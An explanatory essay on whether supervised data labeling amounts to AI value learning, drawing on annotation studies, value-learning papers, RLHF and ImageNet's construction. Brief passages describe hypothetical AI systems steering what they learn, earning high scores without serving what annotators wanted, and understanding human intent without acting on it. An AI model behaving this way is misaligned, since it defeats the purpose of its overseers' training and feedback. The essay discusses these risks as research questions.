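# Is ordinary supervised labeling already a form of value learning?

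## What are labeling and value learning?

Supervised learning is a standard way of teaching a computer to sort things. People gather examples and attach an answer, called a label, to each one. Training then adjusts a program until it reproduces those labels. A person who supplies labels is an annotator, and a trained model that labels new items is a classifier. For decades annotators have marked photographs as "cat", film reviews as "positive" and online comments as "toxic".

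Value learning is a newer idea than labeling and comes from AI safety research. It means getting a machine to infer from evidence what people want or consider good, so that the machine can act on it. Labeling and value learning seem to overlap. For example, deciding which comments to label toxic looks like a judgment about how people ought to treat each other. Some AI safety writers go further and hold that even a cat detector has learned human preferences about how to sort pictures.

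### From a comment to a classifier

Wikipedia's editors argue about articles on talk pages, and sometimes they attack each other personally. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a classifier to find these attacks. Each raw item is a single comment, such as the invented example "You have obviously never read a book on this, so stop editing."

The comment goes to crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each worker reads it and answers whether it contains a personal attack. Several workers answer for every comment, according to the dataset's page, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*. Suppose ten people read the invented comment and seven answer yes. The simplest way for the researchers to get a label that a program can train on is to take the majority answer, "attack". That answer becomes the comment's ground truth, the label that counts as correct in training and testing, however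 people arrived at it.

To train the model, the program turns each comment into numbers, such as word counts, and the model combines them into a probability that the comment is an attack. A loss function, the rule that sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts, compares this probability with the label and assigns a penalty. The penalty is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a comment labeled "attack", the penalty is about 1.6 if the model gave that label a probability of 0.2, and about 0.36 if it gave 0.7. Over many passes through the labeled comments, training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the total penalty.

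Image recognition works the same way. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's supplement to *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard* describes the two ingredients for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures: a dataset with labels that people provided, and a way of scoring the model, which can be as simple as one point for each correct label. Both procedures reward agreement with the labels, without any reference to harm, civility or what anyone wants from Wikipedia.

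Wulczyn and colleagues collected labels for over 100,000 comments and then had the classifier score 63 million more. They found that its scores were as good as the combined answers of three crowd workers on two measures: how reliably attacks rank above harmless comments, and how closely the ranking of comments matches the annotators' own. That was good enough for research, and the scores showed, for example, that most attacks did not come from a few malicious users. But because they judged the classifier against other crowd workers' answers, this kind of test cannot reveal a mistake that the whole crowd shares.

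The ground truth in every project comes from a particular process, and sometimes an odd one. For *ToxiTwitch* (2026), a study of chat on the streaming site Twitch, three annotators followed a detailed codebook, and the majority label was used. For each channel, they labeled 500 emote-heavy comments that the researchers had chosen from those an existing toxicity classifier predicted to be toxic, rather than a random sample of the chat. An earlier model, itself trained on labels, therefore helped determine what the new annotators judged. The survey *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025) lists researchers, student assistants, volunteers, native speakers and crowd workers among the annotators of such data, and notes that some studies do not describe their annotation procedure at all.

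Language models now do some of this labeling too. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) asks them to act as careful content moderators and compares their verdicts on comments under news articles with existing "gold" labels. One measure it uses is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In five of the paper's settings, where the labeler also sees the comment being replied to, kappa is low, between 0.16 and 0.29. This could mean that the models are bad at spotting toxicity or that the gold labels are unreliable.

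### Machines that learn what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, started from a complaint about reinforcement learning, the method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The goal of such an agent is the reward, Dewey argued, and that goal does not match human goals. Dewey's alternative is an agent that starts out not knowing what its goal is. It has a pool of candidate utility functions, where a utility function is a rule that gives every possible course of events a number, higher for better. It also has a probability for each candidate, and these probabilities shift with the evidence. If *h* stands for a complete history of what the agent does and observes, the agent values that history at

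V(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the sum runs over all the candidates U. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected V.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a moderation agent considers two candidates equally likely: the goal is to remove only personal attacks, or it is to remove everything rude. The agent then sees an editor restore a rude comment about an article's sources. Its designers have specified that editors would do this 80% of the time if the first candidate were right and 20% of the time if the second were. By Bayes' rule, the first candidate now has a probability of 0.8. When another rude comment about sources arrives, removing it is worth −1 under the first candidate and +1 under the second, so removal has an expected value of −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. Leaving the comment up is worth 0, so the agent does that.

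The result depends mostly on the 80% and 20%, which the agent did not discover. Dewey's definition allows for this, since a value learner can learn any utility function if its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* notes that, because V depends only on the history, the agent is mathematically the same as one with a single, complicated utility function that never changes. Whatever the agent learns about people therefore has to enter through P(U | h). Labels could serve as the evidence there, but the formula does not specify what a label is evidence of.

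Unlike the Wikipedia classifier, a value learner also acts while it is still learning. If it already has some values, it may have a reason to steer what it learns next. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when certain kinds of agent face this problem and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. A program that only scores comments does not have this problem, because it cannot influence what the annotators read or answer.

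In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) suggests that a system might learn values from labeled data. Nobody can write a rule by hand that identifies cats in a video, Soares observes, but people can train a system to recognize them, and the same approach might work for values. Soares calls this inductive value learning and sketches a system that would do it. The system builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes and takes the action that leads to the best one. Labeled training data changes how the system rates outcomes.

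This differs from cat recognition in two ways. The system classifies outcomes rather than images, and its ratings decide what it does. The first difference causes a problem when the system's model of the world changes. Soares imagines programmers who want a system to make diamond, and who label outcomes by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the system adopts a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may then find no "carbon atoms" in its model, leaving the labels with nothing to refer to. A value learner therefore needs a way to track what its labels referred to, as well as a good fit to them.

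Soares's definition has two parts because of the second difference. A system has to learn in detail what people do and do not consider valuable, and this knowledge has to motivate it.

Later writers have not settled on one definition. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act according to human values. They found the definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Their search ended in November 2023, so newer work may define the term better. The lack of an agreed definition matters for the question about labeling because, under a broad enough definition, every spam filter is a value learner.

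### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Definitions of value learning leave open how much the machine has to learn. In *ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, an AI learns someone's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after that person dies. At the narrow end, it learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

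Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and in many such cases they may not have a single coherent preference. The narrow version looks tractable, but it may be inadequate once machines can make much better plans than people can. Christiano still expects it to achieve more than it first appears to. A system could learn robust goals, such as leaving its users in effective control, and keep asking them questions as new situations come up.

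Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning a little differently. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the ambitious project as inferring from human behavior an explicit utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that an AI maximizing it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Success would define the right behavior but not guarantee it, since a system might act on the function before it had finished learning it, or meet situations in which the function no longer holds. *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow kind as anything that produces the behavior people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest form imitates a supervisor. Domains can be small (which food someone likes) or very large (what they want from life), so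 narrow methods also form a spectrum.

Shah's definition depends on what the system does, so a system can meet it without representing any preference. Christiano's requires the system to have learned the goals that someone is pursuing. A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that simply copying human behavior seems to count as value learning under Shah's definition but not under Christiano's. Shah agreed that the wordings differ but thought that both refer to the same thing. A classifier that copies annotators' verdicts could therefore count as value learning under one wording and not the other.

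### Labels in the training of language models

The best-known method for aligning language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also starts with labeling. Annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. This preference is a label like any other, except that it applies to a pair of answers. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answers annotators tended to prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well.

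In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind drew an early analogy between learning a user's intentions and ordinary classification. They reasoned that machine learning can pick up what visually distinguishes cats from dogs, given enough labeled data, so it could reasonably pick up the equally fuzzy concepts behind a user's intentions. Their approach explicitly assumes that a system can learn those intentions accurately enough.

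### Three readings of the question

The claim that labeling is already value learning could mean any of three things. The weakest is that labels carry evidence of someone's values. One could test this by holding the comment fixed and varying the annotator or the wording of the question. If people with different convictions label the same comments in predictably different ways, the labels contain information about those convictions, but they contain much less if the answers vary only with tiredness or unclear instructions. The Wikipedia dataset includes some demographic data on each crowd worker, which allows a rough comparison, although age or gender is a poor stand-in for a person's values.

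A stronger claim is that fitting the labels recovers the values behind them. High accuracy on fresh comments from the same source would not establish this. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a program trained to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back from training but poorly on new ones, because the tank pictures came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny one, and the program had learned to detect brightness. The most telling evidence would come from cases where rival explanations of the labels make different predictions, such as a polite comment meant to humiliate or a string of swear words between friends. It would also help to know whether the labels fit only one set of values or several equally well.

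In its strongest sense, value learning means that the trained system will act on the values it has learned. A comment classifier only produces a number, and people decide what to do with it. One example is Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, which goes out of service after December 31, 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 29 papers that used its scores to filter the training data of language models and 61 that used them to evaluate such models. In all of these papers, researchers chose how to use the scores.

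For a system that selects its own actions, evidence of value learning must come from its behavior, especially in situations where it could earn a high score without giving the annotators what they wanted. The standard thought experiment is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build an AI around a trained recognizer of human happiness. Knowing what people meant also does not guarantee acting on it. Soares points out that humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

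## Does a label state a fact or express a preference?

Annotators answer questions that range from matters of fact to matters of opinion. On matters of opinion, they may give their own view or guess at someone else's. Whether a label is evidence of values, and of whose values, therefore depends on what the annotator had to judge.

### From digits to toxic comments

Labeling handwritten digits is close to the factual end. The annotator decides which of ten numerals the writer meant. A careless 1 can look like a 7, but the writer meant one or the other and could say which. Annotators with very different politics or manners will give the same answers.

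Naming the object in a photograph takes more judgment, because several names can be true at once. A picture of a Labrador on a sofa could correctly be labeled "Labrador", "dog", "pet" or "sofa". The annotator has to choose the best label, which depends on how English speakers use those words and on why the researchers want the pictures sorted. It is therefore partly true that a cat detector has learned human preferences about sorting pictures, but those preferences are mostly conventions about words. People choose "cat" whether they love or hate cats, so the label contains almost no information about what they want.

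Even technical tasks leave some room for opinion. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on) among the tasks with an objective answer. But *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites it as a seemingly objective task on which annotators still have subjective disagreements. Disagreements of this kind, such as whether a word is an adjective, have little to do with how people should live.

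In sentiment labeling, the annotator judges a writer's attitude. They read a sentence from a film review and decide whether it is positive or negative. The writer knows what they thought of the film, but the annotator usually cannot ask them.

Even the writer of a comment can't settle whether it is toxic. They may sincerely believe it was a harmless joke, and readers may still reasonably call it toxic. Annotators have to decide what counts as going too far, and their answers differ between groups. In some other datasets, the label is itself a judgment about right and wrong. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced *ETHICS*, a dataset that tests whether models can predict people's moral judgments about short scenarios. For example, taking a penny lying on the street is usually acceptable, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not.

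### Words that describe and judge at once

"Toxic" is hard to classify as fact or opinion because calling a comment toxic both describes it, perhaps as insulting, and condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, and other examples are "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish". Calling an act selfish criticizes it and also implies that someone put their own interests ahead of other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong, which evaluate something without describing it in much detail. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, held that the way the world is determines whether one applies, and that when one does apply, it often gives people a reason to act.

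The questions annotators answer are full of such words, including "offensive", "hateful" and "abusive". The problem also arises outside online speech. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, argues that "intelligence" is a thick concept and gives "health" as another example.

An argument Philippa Foot made in 1958 about the word "rude" suggests that an annotator who applies a thick word has to share the evaluation in it. Foot thought that someone who accepts that a remark causes offense by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Calling it rude condemns it, so a factual description seems to imply a condemnation. If Foot is right, an annotator who accepts those facts about a comment is already committed to condemning it.

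A common reply to Foot, modeled on one by the philosopher R. M. Hare, uses words whose associated values many people reject, such as "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, anyone who agrees that a dance is an overt sexual display must agree that it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. But many people would accept the description and see nothing bad in the dance. They could still call it "lewd" in scare quotes, meaning only that it is the kind of thing others call lewd. Foot's defenders answer that a prune is still a prune even if someone dislikes the word and insists on "dried plum". Philosophers still disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only part of how people typically use it.

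Whoever is right about meaning, people can clearly apply such words without sharing the values behind them. A worker paid to find lewd pictures can do the job well while seeing nothing wrong with any of them. The labels then show that the worker knows how some community uses the word, so they are evidence of that community's standards but reveal very little about the worker's own.

A classifier trained on these labels has to predict how the community would apply the word to new cases, and John McDowell's "disentangling argument" bears on whether it can. McDowell argued against the view that a thick concept splits neatly into a description, which determines what the word applies to, and an attitude attached to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains the argument with the word "chaste". If the description alone determined what the word applies to, an outsider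 who didn't understand the sexual morality behind it could learn the description and then predict what insiders would call chaste. McDowell thought an outsider could not do this, and concluded that the description and the attitude cannot be separated in that way.

A text classifier closely resembles McDowell's outsider, since it is trained on many examples of what people call rude but was not raised among them. If it predicts their verdicts well in new kinds of cases, then either an outsider can predict them better than McDowell believed or the classifier has learned something of the insiders' point of view. Learning that point of view would not amount to sharing the insiders' values. Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, said only that an anthropologist has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like "chaste", which does not require adopting the morality behind it.

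### Whose opinion is a sentiment label?

Film reviews became an early test bed for sentiment classifiers partly because many reviewers rate the film themselves. For *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) collected reviews from an internet newsgroup, keeping only those in which the reviewer gave stars or a numerical score. A program converted the scores into positive, negative or neutral, so nobody had to label anything by hand. This produced 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews by 144 people. The researchers then deleted the ratings from the text and trained classifiers to recover them. The best classifier was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 58% and 64% for simple word lists written by two graduate students.

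Each of these labels came from the person whose opinion it describes. One reviewer admitted that a film was "a really awful movie", compared it to hell, and then added "But I loved it". The review is positive because its author enjoyed the film, even if a stranger might read most of it as negative. A star rating of this kind is fairly direct evidence of a preference.

A star rating is still imperfect evidence of a reviewer's preference. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, point out that critics use their scales differently. According to the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which they quote, 2.5 stars out of 4 is always negative from Roger Ebert but can be positive from other critics. They also quote a critic who warned that a review's text sometimes fails to reflect the overall impression that the grade is supposed to capture. A reviewer may also give a high rating to a film they respect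 but would never watch again.

Pang and Lee wanted to recover the reviewer's "true" recommendation, so they cared more about whether readers agreed with the reviewer than with each other. In a small pilot study, they read pairs of reviews by the same reviewer, with the ratings removed, and judged which was more positive or whether they were equal. They were always right when the ratings differed by at least one and a half stars. They were right 83% of the time when the difference was one star, 69% when it was half a star, and 55% when the ratings were equal. Guessing at random would give 33%. Careful readers can therefore detect large differences in a reviewer's opinion from the text, but they often miss small ones.

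For the same paper, Pang and Lee also collected 10,662 short extracts from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, most of them one sentence long. Each extract took the label of the review it came from, so a complaint taken from a glowing review counts as positive. Some labels also didn't come directly from the critics, because Rotten Tomatoes converts critics' different scales into one and labels reviews that have no rating.

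Eight years later, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) relabeled the same extracts to create the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They split the extracts into 215,154 phrases and paid crowd workers to rate each one. The workers saw phrases such as "nerdy folks" in random order and moved a slider between "very negative" and "very positive". Three people rated each phrase. The original labels had divided the extracts evenly into positive and negative, but Socher and colleagues found that readers could consider many of them neutral.

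Neither set of labels is wrong. The 2005 labels record whether a critic recommended the film, while the 2013 labels record how a phrase comes across to a reader. The crowd workers did not need to have seen the film, and their ratings express no wish about it. A classifier trained on those ratings, such as Socher and colleagues' model, which reached 85.4% accuracy on whole sentences, has learned how positive a sentence sounds to strangers. That is related to what the critic wanted other people to watch, but not the same.

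Li and colleagues measured how far other labelers' judgments of the emotions in a post differ from the writer's own. They asked 123 social media users for 729 of their own posts and had each user mark the emotions expressed in them, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labeled every post. Agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The researchers also used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a labeler finds the right emotions without adding wrong ones. Annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32 on average, annotators who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40.

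Exact matches are unlikely with 28 overlapping options, so these numbers probably overstate how badly people misread each other. They still suggest that outsiders' labels are weak evidence of what an author felt. Those labels may be good evidence of how readers respond, and Li and colleagues accept outside annotators for toxicity, where varied reactions from readers are useful.

Having writers label their own texts does not completely solve the problem. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) compared writers' and readers' emotion labels on 2,640 texts. The model matched the readers' labels better than the writers', with F1 scores of about 0.47 and 0.40, even though it had not been trained to predict the readers' labels. This is probably because readers and models have only the text, while a writer also knows what happened that day.

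High agreement between annotators does not reliably show that they have understood the author. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), which describes a collection of news headlines labeled for emotion, cites an earlier finding by Buechel and Hahn that annotators agree more when asked to take the reader's perspective. A project that chooses its question to get high agreement could therefore stop measuring what the author felt without anyone noticing. *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) deals with this by separating the author, the reader and the text, and counting only the sentiment that the text expressly states.

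Annotators can even label values without expressing their own. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, used a dataset of 9,324 arguments for which annotators had picked the human values behind each argument from a list of 54. One argument favors a multi-party political system because it would bring in fresh ideas. An annotator, called Alice in the paper, connects it with universalism, since such a system gives everyone equal opportunities, while another, Bob, connects it with achievement and personal security. Neither has said whether they support a multi-party system. They are guessing why someone else might, although Bob may notice security in the argument because security matters to him.

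### Inviting an opinion or imposing one

Researchers who collect labels for hate speech have to decide whose opinion they want. Röttger and colleagues describe two approaches and recommend choosing one deliberately. In the first, researchers ask annotators for their own views, which turns the dataset into a kind of survey. Someone studying what people find hateful needs this approach. In the second, researchers write detailed guidelines and ask annotators to apply them regardless of their own views, as a social media company needs to do if it wants to enforce its content policy.

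Röttger and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, gave them a link to detailed guidelines, and told them to disregard their personal feelings. The third group answered the same question about criteria but received only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

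| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators, as Cohen's kappa does, but works for more than two. With detailed guidelines, people who would otherwise have disagreed mostly gave the same answers. The short definition did not increase agreement, and the posts that divided the annotators who received it did not differ systematically from those that divided the opinion group. These annotators had apparently relied on their own views, even though they were asked about criteria.

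The researchers deliberately chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher in all three groups, but the comparison between the groups still holds. High agreement shows that annotators could apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech well. Those labels mainly reflect the values of whoever wrote the guidelines.

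In practice, it is often hard to tell whose views a dataset contains. Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and found that some fit neither approach. For one dataset, annotators received 11 specific criteria, but these included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves what was problematic. Labels like these mix the researchers' standards with the annotators' in unknown proportions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for every item, because most projects lose that information. That record would at least show which labels follow from a written rule.

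### Judging a feature and judging a violation

Guidelines seem to offer a way to keep values out of labeling. The people in charge write a rule, annotators report only the relevant facts, and a program checks whether the rule was broken. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether the rule was broken. They wrote four fictional rules based on real ones. Each rule lists three features, and an item breaks the rule if it has any of them.

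| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruits and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

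Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labeled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, annotators who did not know about the rule said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever an annotator ticked at least one feature. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The two conditions produced what are called descriptive and normative labels. No one took part in both conditions for the same setting.

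Logically the two methods should agree, but people found fewer violations when they judged the violations themselves (the normative condition). The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Annotators in the normative condition were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. For example, they were less likely to describe the dog in the same photograph as "large" when that answer could get the dog banned.

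Balagopalan and colleagues also tested items individually and found that 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments received significantly different labels in the two conditions. At their significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone could flag up to 5% of items, so the item-level result for comments is weak, although the average difference across all 2,000 comments was statistically significant. The effect was larger for items that people found hard to judge. Among meals on which at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed, 63% received significantly different labels.

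Missing context is not the main reason that descriptive and normative labels differ. It could matter, because annotators who see the rule may know more about the setting, and "high skin exposure" may mean one thing at an office and another on a night out. To check this, the researchers added a condition in which people learned the purpose, such as judging whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space, before reporting features, but did not see a rule. Their answers still differed from the normative ones on average in all four settings. The extra context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers for meals and dogs, and for comments it increased the share of items that differed from the normative labels from about 4% to 10%.

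The researchers trained standard image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels, then tested them on new items with normative labels. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise (mistaken labels) or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although those results varied a lot between training runs. The models are small by current standards, but a stronger model trained on descriptive labels would not obviously do better, because reproducing those labels more faithfully also means reproducing their severity.

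Röttger and colleagues call labeling "descriptive" when it invites annotators' own beliefs. Balagopalan and colleagues use the word differently. They would call both of the earlier team's approaches descriptive, because annotators in that study decided whether a post was hateful or fit a definition of hate speech, not whether somebody had broken a rule. The difference is small, since a platform that bans hate speech would treat a post that fits the definition as a violation. But results from the four settings suggest that annotators may answer differently when they know they are judging whether somebody broke a rule, and detailed guidelines alone would not reveal this.

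### Are people avoiding false accusations?

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh their mistakes differently in the two conditions. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly finding a violation may harm its owner. An annotator who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large is sure enough to tick "large". But if banning an acceptable dog seems three times as bad as admitting an unacceptable one, the annotator should be more than 75% sure before finding a violation, and so answers no.

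Several results fit this explanation. Extra caution should matter most in borderline cases, and the differences were mostly larger for disputed items. The researchers also ruled out some alternative explanations on a sample of their data. The results did not change significantly when they asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule, or when they asked about the features before the violation.

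The gaps were largest for plates of food and dogs, which is harder to explain. If annotators were afraid of wronging someone, one might expect the largest gaps where they judged a person's clothes or words. Perhaps "large" and "high sugar content" are especially vague and produce more borderline cases, or perhaps annotators imagined a family losing its home over a pet. The researchers did not ask annotators what they thought would happen after a violation.

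Part of the gap might also come from how the researchers counted violations. In the descriptive condition, an annotator had three chances to report one. If people wrongly tick an absent feature 5% of the time, independently for each feature, about 14% of answers about acceptable items will count as violations. A single question about the rule leaves less room for such errors. The counting method cannot easily explain the whole gap, because annotators in the normative condition also ticked individual features less often. But they usually answered the feature questions right after saying whether the rule had been broken, and ticking a feature after answering "no violation" would have contradicted their earlier answer.

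Balagopalan told MIT News that the team did not explicitly test why the difference occurs. One test would keep the rule and photographs the same but tell some annotators that a violation leads to a friendly reminder and others that it leads to eviction. If reluctance to punish explains the difference, the second group should find fewer violations. Normative labels would then combine a belief about the dog with an attitude toward punishing its owner, and a "no" could mean that the annotator thought the dog was small or that the owner deserved the benefit of the doubt.

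## What judgments were built into ImageNet?

Annotators shape a dataset, but so do the people who decide which categories exist, where the pictures come from and how much agreement among annotators is enough. ImageNet is a good case for studying these decisions because both its creators and its critics have examined them in detail. The full collection has about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, but most research uses only the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet Challenge, an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017.

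### Choosing the categories

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh", and arranges these sets from general to specific. In 2009 the ImageNet team set out to illustrate WordNet's nouns with photographs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), co-written by two of ImageNet's creators, Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li, describes how the team did it.

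Using WordNet saved the team from inventing thousands of categories. It also meant that people cataloging English had already decided which things count as different. For example, ImageNet has one set of photographs for "assistant professor" and another for "associate professor".

The challenge's organizers then had to choose 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organizers first picked categories at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", because it is hard to mark exactly where the beach is in a picture. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test whether programs could make finer distinctions.

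The 1,000 categories in the ImageNet challenge include 24 breeds of terrier but only three kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A classifier has to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but it has no label for a nurse. The organizers wanted a hard test of computer vision, and dog breeds provided one. They presumably didn't think that terriers matter more than nurses. The list of categories reflects their research goal, but a model can't work out that goal from the pictures.

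### Finding and approving the pictures

For each category, the ImageNet team's software sent the synonyms to several search engines. It often added a word from the more general category, as in "whippet dog", and also searched in other languages. Search engines at the time mostly matched captions and tags, and only about 10% of their results were accurate. But the search still determined the label, because a picture that turned up in a search for whippets could enter ImageNet only as "whippet".

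More than 50,000 crowd workers then checked over 160 million candidate pictures. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained the object, whatever else the picture showed. A picture entered ImageNet if enough workers clicked on it, and the team set a different threshold for each category.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) points out that the workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were. This led to some predictable mistakes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff et al., 2020) shows a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Each label looks plausible to someone who doesn't know that "feather boa" and "school bus" are also categories.

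Sometimes a whole category didn't match its definition. In WordNet, "ear" means a spike of grain, but most of the pictures in that category show corn. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly has learned what search engines returned for a phrase and what workers accepted, which may not be what anyone meant by the phrase.

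### 2,832 kinds of people

The full ImageNet has far more categories of people than the challenge does. Yang and colleagues counted 2,832, with about 1.2 million pictures. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed categories marked as offensive in WordNet, but many slurs and insults remained.

Twelve graduate students from four countries went through the names and flagged 1,593 of them as unsafe. Some were "offensive" in any context, such as racial slurs. Others were "sensitive", such as "orphan" or "theist", which could offend if applied wrongly. Yang and colleagues planned to remove these categories and their 600,040 pictures, which would leave 577,244 pictures of people. They added that a "safe" name is only one that is not offensive in itself, and that it may still be impossible or unethical to infer it from a photograph.

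Yang and colleagues measured the "imageability" of the remaining 1,239 categories to find out which ones pictures could show at all. Crowd workers rated how easily they could form a mental image of each category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The median was 2.60, and only 158 categories scored 4 or more. The researchers recommended training models on those 158 alone. In an earlier post, they gave a median of 2.36, but those ratings also covered sensitive categories.

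The measure has a weakness, which its creators acknowledge. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, probably because people easily picture their own daughters, but a photograph rarely shows whether a woman is somebody's daughter.

### How agreement favored stereotypes

Requiring several workers to agree on a label can keep out bad labels, but for categories that are hard to see, it also affected which pictures ImageNet included. Its pictures for "Bahamian" mostly show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to search engines, which return the most distinctive pictures for a word, and to workers, who reach agreement only on the most distinctive ones.

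An invented example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose that one candidate picture in ten shows traditional costume, and that each worker approves 90% of the costume pictures and 30% of the others. If a single worker decides, costume appears in 25% of the accepted pictures. If at least four out of five workers have to approve, it appears in 77%. This can happen without any worker believing that most Bahamians dress this way, because each one only has to be a little unsure about a person in ordinary clothes.

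ImageNet's system required more agreement on categories that were harder to recognize, so it was probably strictest where this effect was worst. The problem also affects categories other than nationalities. Pictures of mothers mostly show women holding children, and pictures of beekeepers mostly show people with bees, even though beekeepers don't always have bees around them.

A classifier can do well on such categories without learning what they mean. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 of the safe categories, and it was right 55.9% of the time. It did better on categories with high imageability (63.8%) than on the others (53.0%), but there were exceptions. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 for imageability, yet the classifier recognized 89% of its pictures. Many of them showed ancient artifacts instead of people, which made them easy to tell apart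 from pictures of skiers and cashiers.

### "Excavating AI" and its critics

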